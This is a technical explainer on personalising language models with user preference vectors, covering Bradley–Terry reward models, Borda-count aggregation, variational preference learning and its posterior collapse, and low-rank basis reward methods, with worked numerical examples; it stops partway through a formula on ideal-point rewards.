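# Compressing a Person's Preferences into a Vector That Steers an AI Model

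## How a person's choices become a vector of numbers

A preference vector is a short list of numbers that represents what one person wants from an AI model and changes how the model behaves for that person. The idea comes from research on personalising large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies usually personalise a chatbot by adding text about the user to the model's instructions, as Kirk, Liu and colleagues note in *PRISM-X* (2026). Other researchers instead learn a numerical representation of each user from that user's choices between answers. Preference vectors are an attempt to account for individual users, which the standard way of training a model on human choices does not do.

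Two imaginary users, Ana and Ben, illustrate the difficulty. Ana prefers short answers, Ben prefers long ones, and they agree about everything else. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) starts from a similar case, in which one group of users likes concise answers and another likes detailed ones.

### From comparisons to a reward model

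People are better at recognising a good answer than at writing down what makes it good, so developers collect pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees a prompt and two answers and picks the answer they prefer. Developers use many of these choices to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns one number, r(x, y), meant to be higher for answers that people like more.

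The link between rewards and picks is the Bradley–Terry model. It sets the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B at

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Two options with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. An option whose reward is higher by 1 has about a 73% chance, by 2 about 88%, and by 3 about 95%. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 100 and 50 give the same probabilities as rewards of 50 and 0. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible under this formula, which means minimising the sum of −log P over all recorded choices.

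The next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the language model moves from its original version. According to Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, this process ideally makes an answer's new probability proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores.

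Now suppose Ana and Ben each judge 100 pairs of answers that differ only in length. Ana always picks the short answer and Ben the long one. If d is the reward of a short answer minus the reward of a long one, the training loss on the pooled data is −100 log σ(d) − 100 log σ(−d), which is smallest at d = 0. The reward model therefore predicts 50/50 on every pair, even though each user's choices are perfectly predictable. RLHF can't fix this, because the factor e^(βr) is the same for two answers with equal rewards. The length of the chatbot's answers stays where earlier training left it.

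The Bradley–Terry model allows for a person occasionally picking the worse answer, but it assumes that a single set of rewards underlies everyone's choices. It therefore can't distinguish disagreement from indifference. If one person firmly prefers long answers and another firmly prefers short ones, their pooled choices look the same as those of two people who don't care about length and choose at random.

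### Pooled choices as an election

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what happens when a population splits unevenly, as most do. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a person's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as who is choosing, and possibly their mood or the day of the week. They proved that a reward model fitted to choices affected by hidden context ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that people prefer an answer to the others on offer. The Borda count is also a voting rule, which with ranked ballots amounts to awarding points by position.

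An example with five voters shows how the rule works. Ana and two others want the shortest possible answer. Ben and the fifth voter want a full page, would accept two pages, and dislike a two-sentence reply.

| | Two sentences | One page | Two pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and two others | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Ben and one other | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Borda points (2 for 1st, 1 for 2nd) | 6 | 7 | 2 |
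| Average share of comparisons won | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| Reward after Bradley–Terry fitting | 0 | 0.31 | −1.24 |

Three of the five voters prefer the two-sentence answer to the one-page answer. But the fitted reward model ranks the one-page answer first and predicts that 58% of people would choose it over the two-sentence answer, when only 40% do. This happens because all five voters rank the two-page answer below the one-page answer, which raises the one-page answer's reward. Removing the two-page answer from the data puts the two-sentence answer first again, by three votes to two. The learned reward therefore depends on which other answers people saw, including ones that nobody ranked first.

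The proof uses the fact that, at the minimum of the loss, each answer's predicted wins against its rivals must add up to its actual wins. The predicted total rises with the answer's own reward, so an answer with more actual wins must have a higher reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared, while Halpern and colleagues' version holds for any way of sampling the answers. Both versions require unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score, so a real reward model follows the Borda ranking only approximately. The result also depends on keeping the disagreement in the data. Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training, and Halpern and colleagues point out that this produces a different rule, named after Copeland, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority contests they win.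 In the table, Copeland's rule would favour two sentences.

Under either rule, everyone gets the same reward. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) shows that standard RLHF, without the penalty for drifting from the original model, yields a model that always gives the answer with the highest Borda score, so Ana would get a page-long answer every time.

A Borda count also ignores how much a choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly from high-income families. Asked whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, most say no. For them the information is a small nuisance, while for the low-income minority it may decide whether college is affordable. Average benefit favours mentioning the grant, but the Borda count favours leaving it out. The paper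 goes on to prove that no learning method can reliably recover the average benefit from comparisons alone when the context is hidden, however many comparisons it has. (People who understand the rule may also have a reason to misreport what they like.)

### Letting the reward depend on the person

The remedy is to stop hiding the context. In place of r(x, y), the reward model computes r(x, y, z), where z is a vector that belongs to one person. The Bradley–Terry formula stays as it was, except that both rewards now use that person's z:

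P(A over B, for this person) = σ(r(x, A, z) − r(x, B, z)).

A single number, z, is enough to represent Ana's or Ben's preference. Let the reward be z times the length of the answer in hundreds of words, with z = −1 for Ana and z = +1 for Ben. For Ana, a 100-word answer then gets a reward of −1 and a 300-word answer gets −3, so the model predicts that she picks the short one 88% of the time. For Ben, the rewards are +1 and +3, so it predicts that he picks the long one 88% of the time. Both users share the same reward model, and only z differs. The language model can also take z as an input, and RLHF can then train it to write short answers for one value and long answers for the other.

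The example assigns each user the correct z, but real data doesn't include it. z is a latent variable, meaning that researchers can't observe it and must infer it. Knowing which choices came from the same person makes this possible. Without user labels, a hundred comparisons look like noise about length, but sorting them by user shows two people with consistent preferences. Poddar and colleagues stress that their method needs only these labels beyond ordinary RLHF data.

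Sorting by user does not put people's rewards on a common scale. Bradley–Terry rewards have no natural unit, and Poddar and colleagues found that different values of z led to rewards of very different sizes. Ana's rewards might run from −3 to 3 and Ben's from −300 to 300 without Ben caring more than Ana. Comparing how strongly two people feel therefore requires an extra assumption, even when the model ranks answers correctly for each of them.

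### Three kinds of preference vector

Researchers use similar words for three rather different lists of numbers.

In some systems, the numbers are weights that a person sets on named goals. Ana might set brevity to 0.8 and detail to 0.2. She can read this vector and change it if the answers are too curt. But somebody has to choose the list of goals beforehand, and Ana cannot express a preference that is missing from it.

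The z in the formula above is different because its numbers come from choices. For instance, *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) describes each user by 1 to 20 weights, fitted to that user's past comparisons. Nobody names the goals in advance, so the method can pick up tastes that the user never put into words, but the numbers also have no labels. The fourth entry in Ana's vector might track length, a blend of length and politeness, or nothing a person would recognise.

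The phrase can also refer to a direction in a model's activations, the numbers that a network computes internally while it processes text. To find one, researchers prompt a model to answer in two contrasting styles, such as tersely and at length, and subtract the average activations for the first style from the average for the second. Adding the resulting steering vector to the activations while the model writes pushes its answers towards the second style. The vector has as many entries as the model's internal layer has dimensions, which is 4,096 in the reward model that Eldagla and colleagues use. It describes a trait of the model's output, so somebody must still decide which vectors to add for a particular user and how strongly.

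The weights a person states may not match the numbers inferred from their choices. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) surveyed people on how important various qualities of an AI model's answers were to them, using a hidden scale from 0 to 100. The same people then talked to models and rated their reasons for choosing the answers they did. These ratings correlated only weakly with the survey ratings. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the design of the task may explain some of the gap, so the weak correlation is not enough to conclude that people don't know what they want.

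Choices are also an imperfect record of what a person wants. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many responses in RLHF data are opinions people made up on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. If Ana clicked carelessly, a vector fitted to her clicks will reflect that carelessness.

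### The data: PRISM, Community Alignment and UltraFeedback-P

Much of the research on inferred preference vectors relies on three datasets. Real people made the choices in PRISM and Community Alignment, but the "users" in UltraFeedback-P are rules applied to scores from an AI model.

PRISM contains ratings from 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who had 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. Each participant first filled in a survey about their background, values and wishes for AI, then wrote prompts on topics of their own choosing, many of them about values or controversial subjects. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a score from 1 to 100. Researchers turn these ratings into comparisons by treating the higher-rated answer as the preferred one. The participants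 all spoke English, and the sample leans White, Western and educated. Kirk and colleagues told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer so that length would not sway the ratings, which means a disagreement like Ana and Ben's would barely show in the data.

There is also not much data per person. The median PRISM participant supplied 19 comparisons, by the count of Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the paper that introduced Community Alignment. Their own dataset has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with a median of 67 each. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, which lets researchers see directly where people disagree about the same answers. (The paper also reports a survey of 15,000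 people, which is a separate study.)

Community Alignment also differs from PRISM in how its answers were generated. Zhang and colleagues had found that 21 leading models gave rather uniform answers to questions of value. Someone grieving might want a reply that affirms their faith, but if all four answers are secular, their choice can't show that. For the opening turn, the researchers therefore prompted one model to write several answers at once that represented diverse values, and added a default answer for comparison. People with different tastes are more likely to choose differently from such a set, which makes it better for studying individual preferences, though perhaps less representative of the answers chatbots ordinarily give.

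Poddar and colleagues built UltraFeedback-P from UltraFeedback, a collection in which Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 rate about 256,000 answers, giving each a separate score from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Each user in UltraFeedback-P always prefers the answer with the higher score on one of these qualities. The version called UF-P-2 has two users, one for helpfulness and one for honesty, while UF-P-4 has four, one for each quality. Poddar and colleagues also discarded the pairs on which all the users agreed or had no preference, so an ordinary reward model gets only about 50% of choices right on UF-P-2, as it does with Ana and Ben. Because the researchers know exactly which score determines each user's choices, they can check whether a method recovers that preference. Real people, by contrast, agree on many pairs, contradict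 themselves and care about several things at once. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that their users are synthetic, and explain that no large, realistic dataset of diverse users' preferences existed when they did the work.

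## Inferring a hidden preference vector with an encoder

Variational Preference Learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in August 2024, trains a second network, called the encoder, to infer a person's preference vector z from a handful of their choices. The encoder outputs z directly, whereas fitting a separate vector for each user requires another round of fitting for every new user. Later researchers found that the encoder can give everyone nearly the same vector, a failure that is easy to miss.

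### From eight choices to a score

Suppose Ana has compared eight pairs of answers. The language-model version of VPL turns her choices into a reward in five steps:

1. A pretrained language model, whose weights stay fixed, reads each prompt together with each answer and converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it.
2. For each pair, a small network combines the embeddings of the chosen and rejected answers into a summary of that choice.
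3. An attention layer, which learns how much weight to give each summary, merges the eight into a mean μ and a variance σ² for every entry of Ana's vector. The mean is the encoder's best guess, and the variance expresses how unsure the guess is.
4. The system draws z at random from the bell curves that these means and variances describe.
5. A second language model, which does change during training, embeds a new prompt and answer. A final network takes this embedding with z attached and outputs the reward r(x, y, z).

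The random draw trains the reward model to work with a range of plausible vectors for Ana. At test time, it would only add noise. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes the usual remedy of setting the variance to zero, so that z equals the mean.

Poddar and colleagues used vectors of 512 entries with the small model GPT-2 and 1,024 with Llama 2, which are short only compared with the text they summarise. They trained on each comparison four or eight times, each time with a different selection of the same user's other choices, and found this repetition essential for larger datasets with more users.

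### Prediction against a penalty

Training adjusts the encoder and the reward model together. For each user, it tries to maximise

E[log P(chosen over rejected | z)] − β · KL(N(μ, σ²) ‖ N(0, 1)).

The left-hand term rewards good predictions. It is the log-probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the person's actual choice, averaged over random draws of z. The right-hand term penalizes departures from the prior, which is the system's assumption about a person before it has data on their choices. Here the prior is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 for every entry of z. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the encoder's bell curve is from the prior. For one entry, it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). It is zero only when the two curves are identical, which means the encoder has learned nothing about the person. The number β sets the weight of the penalty.

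Ideally, training would maximise the probability of people's choices averaged over every possible z, but calculating that average directly takes too much computing power. The formula comes from variational inference, which gives the method its name and replaces the average with the encoder's guess. When β is 1, the formula is a lower bound on the quantity that training would ideally maximise.

The penalty also keeps all users' vectors in the same region. Without it, the encoder could scatter them anywhere, and the reward model would learn to give sensible scores only at those scattered points, so a new user's vector might fall where its scores are unreliable. Keeping the vectors in one region also matters when developers train a policy (the model that acts or writes answers), because Poddar and colleagues draw the vectors for that stage from the prior.

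If the penalty is too strong, however, the vector stops carrying information about the user. Suppose again that Ana and Ben have one-number vectors centred on −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. When the system compares a 100-word answer with a 300-word one, using z cuts the average prediction loss from 0.69 to about 0.18. The penalty for each user's vector, before it is multiplied by β, is 0.82. If β is 1 and each penalty is set against a single comparison, the total loss is 1.00, which is worse than the 0.69 the system would get by ignoring both users. At β = 0.01 the total is about 0.19, so using the vector is better.

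For their language experiments, Poddar and colleagues report a β of 0.0001 on a simple dataset about pets and 0.0 on UltraFeedback-P, so the penalty did not affect their UltraFeedback-P results.

### Comparable rewards and useful questions

Because Bradley–Terry rewards have no natural unit, a user whose rewards happen to be large would dominate training when one policy learns from many users at once. Poddar and colleagues therefore replace each reward with the average probability that the person would prefer that answer to the others:

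r′(A, z) = average over other answers B of P(A over B | z).

If Ana scores three answers at 3, 0 and −3, their new rewards are about 0.98, 0.5 and 0.02. Ben's scores of 300, 0 and −300 become 1, 0.5 and 0. This is the Borda count again, computed for one person instead of a crowd. In a simulated maze, the rescaled rewards led to more successful behaviour than raw rewards, while dividing by each user's average reward failed badly. The rescaling puts everyone's rewards between 0 and 1 however strongly they feel, so it can't show whether Ben cares more than Ana.

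The variance also helps choose what to ask a new user. Asking the user to choose between a short answer and a long one would show whether they resemble Ana or Ben, while a choice between two answers of equal length would reveal nothing about this. VPL can find useful questions automatically. For each candidate set of questions, the encoder computes the vector that would follow from every possible pattern of replies (four patterns for two questions, 256 for eight). The system then picks the set whose replies would, on average, most reduce its uncertainty about z.

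In the simulated control tasks, this selection gave the same performance with half as many questions. Poddar and colleagues suggested using it with language models but did not test it there. The selection would need a reliable variance from the encoder, but when β is 0, nothing in the objective stops the encoder from shrinking the variance towards zero, even when it has little data about the person.

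### The original experiments

Poddar and colleagues simulated every user in their experiments. In the control tasks, each user was a rule for scoring a robot's behavior. In a maze, users differed over which place the robot should reach. In a virtual home, they differed over which of five places a bowl belonged in, and a larger version had 100 users with their own rankings of those places. In the maze, a robot trained on a single shared reward headed for the wrong goal, whereas VPL inferred the user's goal from a few comparisons and usually reached it.

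For the pets dataset, GPT-4 wrote 100 sentences about each of four animals. Two simulated groups both liked birds most and rabbits least, but one preferred dogs to cats and the other cats to dogs. VPL predicted every choice correctly. An ordinary reward model got 95% right overall, but only 63% on comparisons between dogs and cats. When people agree about most things, a high average can hide poor accuracy on the things they disagree about.

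UltraFeedback-P was harder. With two types of user, VPL raised accuracy from 50% to 75% using GPT-2, and from 47% to 76% in a single run using Llama 2. With four types, it raised accuracy from 53% to 61%. An ordinary reward model trained only on the honesty user's choices reached 77%. This suggests that VPL captured only part of what the four types wanted, although honesty may be easier to predict than the other qualities.

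VPL also tolerated some careless choices. It still beat the ordinary model when the researchers reversed a quarter of the choices given to the encoder at test time. When they reversed half, the choices carried no information, and VPL did no better than the ordinary model.

The eight choices came from a fixed pool of comparisons (100 for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama 2), so the experiment resembles asking each new user to fill in part of a questionnaire. Poddar and colleagues say they would like to learn instead from preferences that come up in conversation.

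### Posterior collapse

In March 2026 a second team, Kim and Kim, reported in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that VPL often learns nothing about its users. They trained it with two newer language models, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. On the four-type data, the encoder gave every user practically the same vector, and the reward model did not use it. Researchers had already seen this failure, called posterior collapse, in other systems with the same kind of encoder, but Kim and Kim believe they were the first to report it in preference learning.

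They give two reasons why the reward model comes to ignore z. First, the encoder must compress long, varied texts and noisy choices into one vector, which is difficult and often makes its learning unstable. Second, the reward model can do fairly well without z, because it has access to the whole prompt and answer, and people agree often enough for a shared reward to predict many choices.

These two problems reinforce each other. Once the reward model stops using z, better vectors no longer improve its predictions, so training no longer pushes the encoder to produce them. Only the penalty still affects the encoder, and it pushes every mean to 0 and every variance to 1. Kim and Kim confirmed this by replacing the inferred vectors with random draws from the prior, which made almost no difference to the predictions. The result is an ordinary reward model with some unused parts, and it tends to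 follow the majority as ordinary reward models do.

A more capable reward model may make the problem worse. On the pets data, VPL scored 99.7% with the 3-billion-parameter Llama but 75.3% with the 8-billion-parameter one. This compares only two models, but the larger model's lower score is consistent with the explanation.

### Reversing every choice

To test for collapse, Kim and Kim take a user's comparisons, swap the chosen and rejected answers in every pair, and give the result to the encoder as if it came from a new person. Ana always picks the short answer, so swapping her choices gives Ben's. A working encoder's output should therefore change substantially. On the pets data, the means changed sign, for example from −1 to +1, while the variances stayed about the same, which makes sense because reversed choices express the opposite preference but are just as informative. A collapsed encoder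 gave the same output before and after the swap.

They also count active units, the entries of the vector whose mean varies noticeably from user to user (specifically, with a variance above 0.005). A score of 0% means that no entry responds to who the user is. With the larger Llama and β set to 0.000003, the results on Kim and Kim's versions of the two datasets were:

| | Two types: accuracy | Two types: active units | Four types: accuracy | Four types: active units |
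|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single shared reward | 62.6% | – | 57.4% | – |
| VPL | 62.7% | 91% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Swap-guided Preference Learning | 63.7% | 97% | 62.2% | 96% |

On the four-type data, VPL had no active units at any of the three values of β that Kim and Kim tried, with either language model. Its accuracy stayed at about 57%, the same as with a single shared reward. The new method scored about 62% throughout.

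A high count of active entries doesn't show that the vectors help to predict users' choices. In the two-type results, 91% of VPL's entries were active, so the vectors differed between users, yet VPL's accuracy was no better than the shared reward's. A high count also doesn't mean that the encoder has found hundreds of separate preferences. Replies to eight fixed questions can form only 256 patterns, so most of the 1,024 entries must carry overlapping information.

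These figures are not directly comparable with Poddar and colleagues', even though both teams call their data UltraFeedback-P. In the original two-type test, a shared reward scored 50% because the two users disagreed on every pair. It scores 62% in Kim and Kim's test, which suggests that their users agree on many pairs. That leaves less for a vector to add, which may partly explain why Kim and Kim's experiments showed collapse while the original ones showed a clear gain.

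### A three-part fix

Swap-guided Preference Learning, or SPL, builds the mirror pattern into training. Its first component is an extra loss,

½(1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)) + η · ½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap)),

where ℓ is the logarithm of the variance, η is a small weight, and cos is 1 for lists of numbers that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. The loss is zero when swapping reverses the means and leaves the pattern of variances alone. An encoder that gives the same output for Ana and for her mirror image pays a cost.

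SPL also changes the shape of the encoder's guess, which starts as a bell curve with one peak. A few choices might fit two quite different kinds of user, such as one who cares about honesty and one who cares about truthfulness, so the guess may need more than one peak. SPL therefore passes the vector through two transformations, called a flow, which can bend a single peak into several. Each transformation shifts and stretches the vector, using an additional list of numbers that the encoder outputs. This list is c for the original choices and c_swap for the swapped ones. The part that reverses under swapping, ½(c − c_swap), controls the shift, and the part that stays the same, ½(c + c_swap), controls the stretch. On the four-type data, the larger Llama reached 62.2% with this split and 60.6% with an ordinary flow that lacks it.

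The remaining component changes how the reward model uses z. VPL attaches z to the end of the answer's embedding, where the reward model can easily ignore it. SPL uses z to rescale and shift every entry of the embedding, so the same answer gets a different embedding depending on the user. Kim and Kim say this gives z more influence when the evidence about a person is clearer. When they reversed a quarter of the choices in the data, the full method scored 61.4% with the smaller Llama, and the version without this component scored 58.1%.

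How much the extra loss contributes is less clear. In the larger Llama, the other two components reached 62.1% accuracy without it, and adding it gained only 0.1 points. In the smaller Llama, removing it cut accuracy from 61.6% to 58.5%. Used alone, neither the extra loss nor the new way of using z prevented collapse in the larger model.

SPL's advantage also shrinks when there are fewer comparisons per user. With two to four instead of up to eight, SPL scored 58.1%, while VPL and the shared reward both scored 56.9%.

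More importantly, the users are still synthetic, and the test users belong to the same four types as the training users. The experiments therefore don't show how the method handles someone who weighs honesty against brevity, or whose tastes match none of the types. The mirror-image users are odd too, since the opposite of someone who values honesty always prefers the less honest answer, and the data contain nobody like that. Eldagla and colleagues have since used real people's choices, from PRISM and Community Alignment, to test a different kind of user vector. Kim and Kim also measured only how well the reward model predicts choices. Like Poddar and colleagues, they did not train a chatbot on the personalised rewards.

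### When each person supplies little data

Collapse may be more likely when the system can't pool people's choices. In federated training, which is meant to protect privacy, each user's device trains on its own data and sends only model updates and summary statistics to a central server. In *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that a device with few comparisons provides little data for the prediction term, so the penalty dominates, much as it did for Ana and Ben at β = 1.

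Their remedy replaces the fixed prior with a mixture of the vectors inferred on other devices, in which each device learns whom to resemble. An additional loss pulls users towards one of two well-separated points. Koo and colleagues tested this on simulated users, half of whom had only comparisons about helpfulness and half only comparisons about harmlessness. They then trained a language model on the resulting rewards and had GPT-4o compare its answers with those of an untrained baseline:

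| Share of comparisons won | Helpfulness, users in training | Helpfulness, new users | Harmlessness, users in training | Harmlessness, new users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best shared-reward method | 47% | 48% | 79% | 79% |
| VPL adapted to federated training | 56% | 49% | 84% | 75% |
| Koo and colleagues' method | 65% | 63% | 94% | 91% |

Plain VPL beat the shared rewards for users it had trained on. With new users, it was barely ahead on helpfulness and fell behind on harmlessness. Koo and colleagues describe it as collapsed, based on plots in which the two groups overlapped. But a fully collapsed model should do no better than a shared reward for anyone, so VPL seems to have learned something about its training users that didn't carry over to new ones. In the published equations, the vector shifts the scores of the two options by amounts that don't depend on what the answers contain, so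 it is hard to see how it could make the reward model favour helpful answers in particular.

Scarce data creates a difficulty that no training method can fully remove. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) connects posterior collapse to a dispute that began with the psychologist Charles Spearman's attempt to measure general intelligence from test scores. A reviewer of Spearman's 1927 book pointed out that several hidden quantities could fit the same scores equally well. Peeters studies a simple linear model in which each observed variable depends on the hidden factors and some noise of its own. This model has more unknowns than observations, and the hidden factors become fully determined only as the number of observed variables grows without limit. Peeters concludes that collapse is a general feature of this family of models,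 not a result of how people train them.

That conclusion is probably too strong for preference vectors. SPL extracted useful information from the same choices that had yielded none with VPL, so VPL's failure was at least partly due to its training method. But the argument explains why a few choices may leave several different vectors equally plausible, even when training succeeds.

### Learning without knowing who chose

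VPL requires labels showing which comparisons came from the same person, but some datasets lack them. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) showed in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* that a system can be trained without these labels. For every comparison in the crowd's data, their method subtracts the embedding of the rejected option from that of the chosen one. It then finds the main directions in which these differences vary, and describes a new user by weights on those directions. Only the new user's comparisons, 15 to 250 depending on the task, must be known to come from the same person.

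The tests used six driving and robot-control tasks, with simulated users who each cared about one goal. The anonymous method predicted held-out choices more accurately than VPL in all six tasks. In one, where a robot arm reached for one of four targets, its accuracy was 94% and VPL's was 52%. Although VPL had the user labels, it did worse than a single shared reward in five of the six tasks.

Kalra and colleagues link VPL's difficulties to posterior collapse, but they document a different failure. In two environments the encoder began to output invalid numbers, which broke the training run, whereas a collapsed encoder outputs valid vectors that contain no information about the user. Another of their results looks more like the collapse that Kim and Kim describe. When they trained VPL on three of the robot arm's four users and tested it on the one left out, it predicted every choice correctly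 for one left-out user and none for another. A model that ignored a new user's answers and treated that user like the ones it was trained on could produce this pattern.

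## Describing each person by weights on shared reward functions

Kalra and colleagues fit weights for each new user, an example of a wider approach borrowed from recommender systems. This approach assumes that each person's tastes are a mixture of a few shared components. A system can learn these components from everyone's choices together, then describe each person with only a few numbers.

### From a table to a formula

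Users' preferences can be represented as a table with one row per user and one column per answer, where each cell holds the reward of that answer for that user. Most cells are unknown, because each person compares only a few pairs of answers. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) fills them in by assuming that the table has low rank, meaning that every row is a weighted sum of the same few rows. These shared rows are the basis reward functions, and each user's weights are their preference vector.

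Suppose two basis functions are enough. One scores short answers +1 and long ones −1, and the other scores formal answers +1 and casual ones −1. Ana and Ben both like formality, and Cara cares only about formality.

| | Weight on brevity | Weight on formality | Short, casual | Short, formal | Long, casual | Long, formal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | −3 | −1 |
| Ben | −2 | 1 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
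| Cara | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 | 2 |

For 1,000 users and 10,000 answers, the full table has 10 million cells, but two basis functions and everyone's weights require only 22,000 numbers. Cara's choices also benefit Ben because they help the system learn what formality is.

A film service has a fixed catalogue, but a chatbot can write an almost unlimited number of answers, so the system has to compute the basis rewards from the text. In LoRe, a pretrained reward model converts the prompt and answer into an embedding e(x, y) of 4,096 numbers. Each basis function k has its own list of 4,096 numbers, v_k, and scores an answer by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Weighting these scores and summing them gives

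r_u(x, y) = w₁ · e(x, y)ᵀv₁ + … + w_K · e(x, y)ᵀv_K = e(x, y)ᵀ V w_u,

where the columns of V are the lists v₁ to v_K. The product V w_u is again a list of 4,096 numbers, so every user has a single direction in the embedding space, and answers that lie further along it get higher rewards. If Δ is the embedding of answer A minus that of answer B, the Bradley–Terry model says that user u prefers A with probability σ(Δᵀ V w_u).

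Training adjusts V and all the users' weights together. With five basis functions and 1,000 users, it adjusts 25,480 numbers, compared with about 2.4 million for VPL in Bose and colleagues' set-up. The embedding stays fixed, so the method can't represent a taste for something the embedding doesn't record.

PReF, introduced in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025), trains a small language model to output the basis scores. This removes the dependence on a fixed embedding but makes training less stable. The formula multiplies two unknowns, the scores and the weights, and training can settle on a poor combination of them. PReF therefore starts from a singular value decomposition, a standard factorisation of the table of recorded choices, and improves on it. This requires different people to have judged the same pairs, which PRISM's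 participants did not do. The researchers instead had GPT-4o play the participants, using their survey profiles, and collected 50 simulated judgements on each pair.

### Fitting a new user

For a new user, the system keeps the basis functions fixed and learns only the weights. Each comparison becomes K numbers, one for each basis function, giving the difference between its scores for the chosen and rejected answers. Finding the weights that make the user's choices most probable is then ordinary logistic regression.

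When a user's choices are perfectly consistent, no finite weight fits them best. If Ana picks the short answer every time, for example, a larger weight on brevity always fits her choices slightly better. PReF keeps the weights finite by adding a penalty of (β/2)‖w‖², which is β/2 times the sum of the squared weights. Suppose β is 1 and the answers in each pair differ by 1 on brevity and are equal on formality. The best weight on brevity is then 0.40 after one choice, 1.18 after five and 2.13 after twenty, and the predicted chance that Ana picks the next short answer is 60%, 76% and 89%, respectively.

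Twenty such questions would still reveal nothing about her taste for formality. PReF therefore chooses each question based on the replies so far. It keeps a matrix H that records how much the replies have revealed about each combination of basis functions, and looks for the pair of answers whose differences φ make φᵀH⁻¹φ largest, because the predicted outcome for that pair is least certain. It then generates two answers at opposite ends of that combination. A question adds the most to H when the model rates the two answers 50/50, and little when the model can already predict the reply. In tests with simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

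VPL's encoder has no such fitting step and may use a long record less well. Shenfeld and colleagues compared VPL with PReF on 84 simulated users, each with two traits, such as liking concise answers and liking humorous ones. VPL's personalised answers beat the original model's 78% of the time with five replies per user and 80% with twenty. PReF's rate rose from 77% to 85%.

### What non-negative weights rule out

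PReF allows negative weights, while LoRe requires weights to be nonnegative and add up to one. LoRe's constraints stop the weights from growing without limit and let a reader treat them as percentages, but they also restrict whose tastes the system can represent.

With one basis function, the only permitted weight is 1, so everyone gets the same reward and the system again predicts 50/50 for Ana and Ben. Dropping the rule that weights must add up to one wouldn't help, because no positive weight can turn a preference for short answers into a dislike of them. Raising the weight from 1 to 3 only makes the model more confident that a user prefers short answers.

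A second basis function solves the problem if training makes it the reverse of the first. Let one column of V be v, which favours short answers, and the other −v. Ana's weights are then (1, 0) and Ben's are (0, 1), while (0.5, 0.5) describes someone who doesn't care about length. In general, K + 1 non-negative weights can replace K signed ones. Each user's direction has to lie between the columns, and K + 1 columns can surround any finite set of users in K dimensions, just as a large enough triangle can enclose any set of points on a sheet of paper.

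Eldagla and colleagues confirmed this on simulated data. They gave 60 artificial users likes and dislikes among ten qualities and had them all judge answers from the same pool of 1,200. At least two users disagreed on 37% of the distinct pairs. With one basis function, LoRe's held-out accuracy was 0.51, about the same as guessing, while their own method, which allows negative weights, scored 0.89. LoRe also reached 0.89 with two basis functions.

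The constraint therefore matters most when a developer uses very few basis functions. The simulated users were also an easy case, because one signed number per user predicted 89% of choices. They probably differed mainly along one dimension, despite the ten qualities. Good predictions did not guarantee that the model had told the users apart. Eldagla and colleagues found that a user's learned direction was closest to that user's true one for only about half of the users.

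The method also splits each person's weights into an average w̄ shared by everyone and a deviation δ_u specific to that person, so w_u = w̄ + δ_u. The population direction is V w̄. Setting every δ_u to zero leaves an ordinary shared reward model, so researchers can measure what the personal part adds.

### Distance from an ideal answer

Under all these formulas, if some of a quality is good for a user, more of it is always better. Ben likes long answers, so lengthening a reply would always raise its reward, even at 10,000 words. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by giving each user an ideal point, an idea Clyde Coombs published in 1950. An answer's reward falls with its squared distance from that point.

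If length L is the only quality that matters and a is the user's ideal length, the reward is

−(L − a)² = −L² + 2aL − a².

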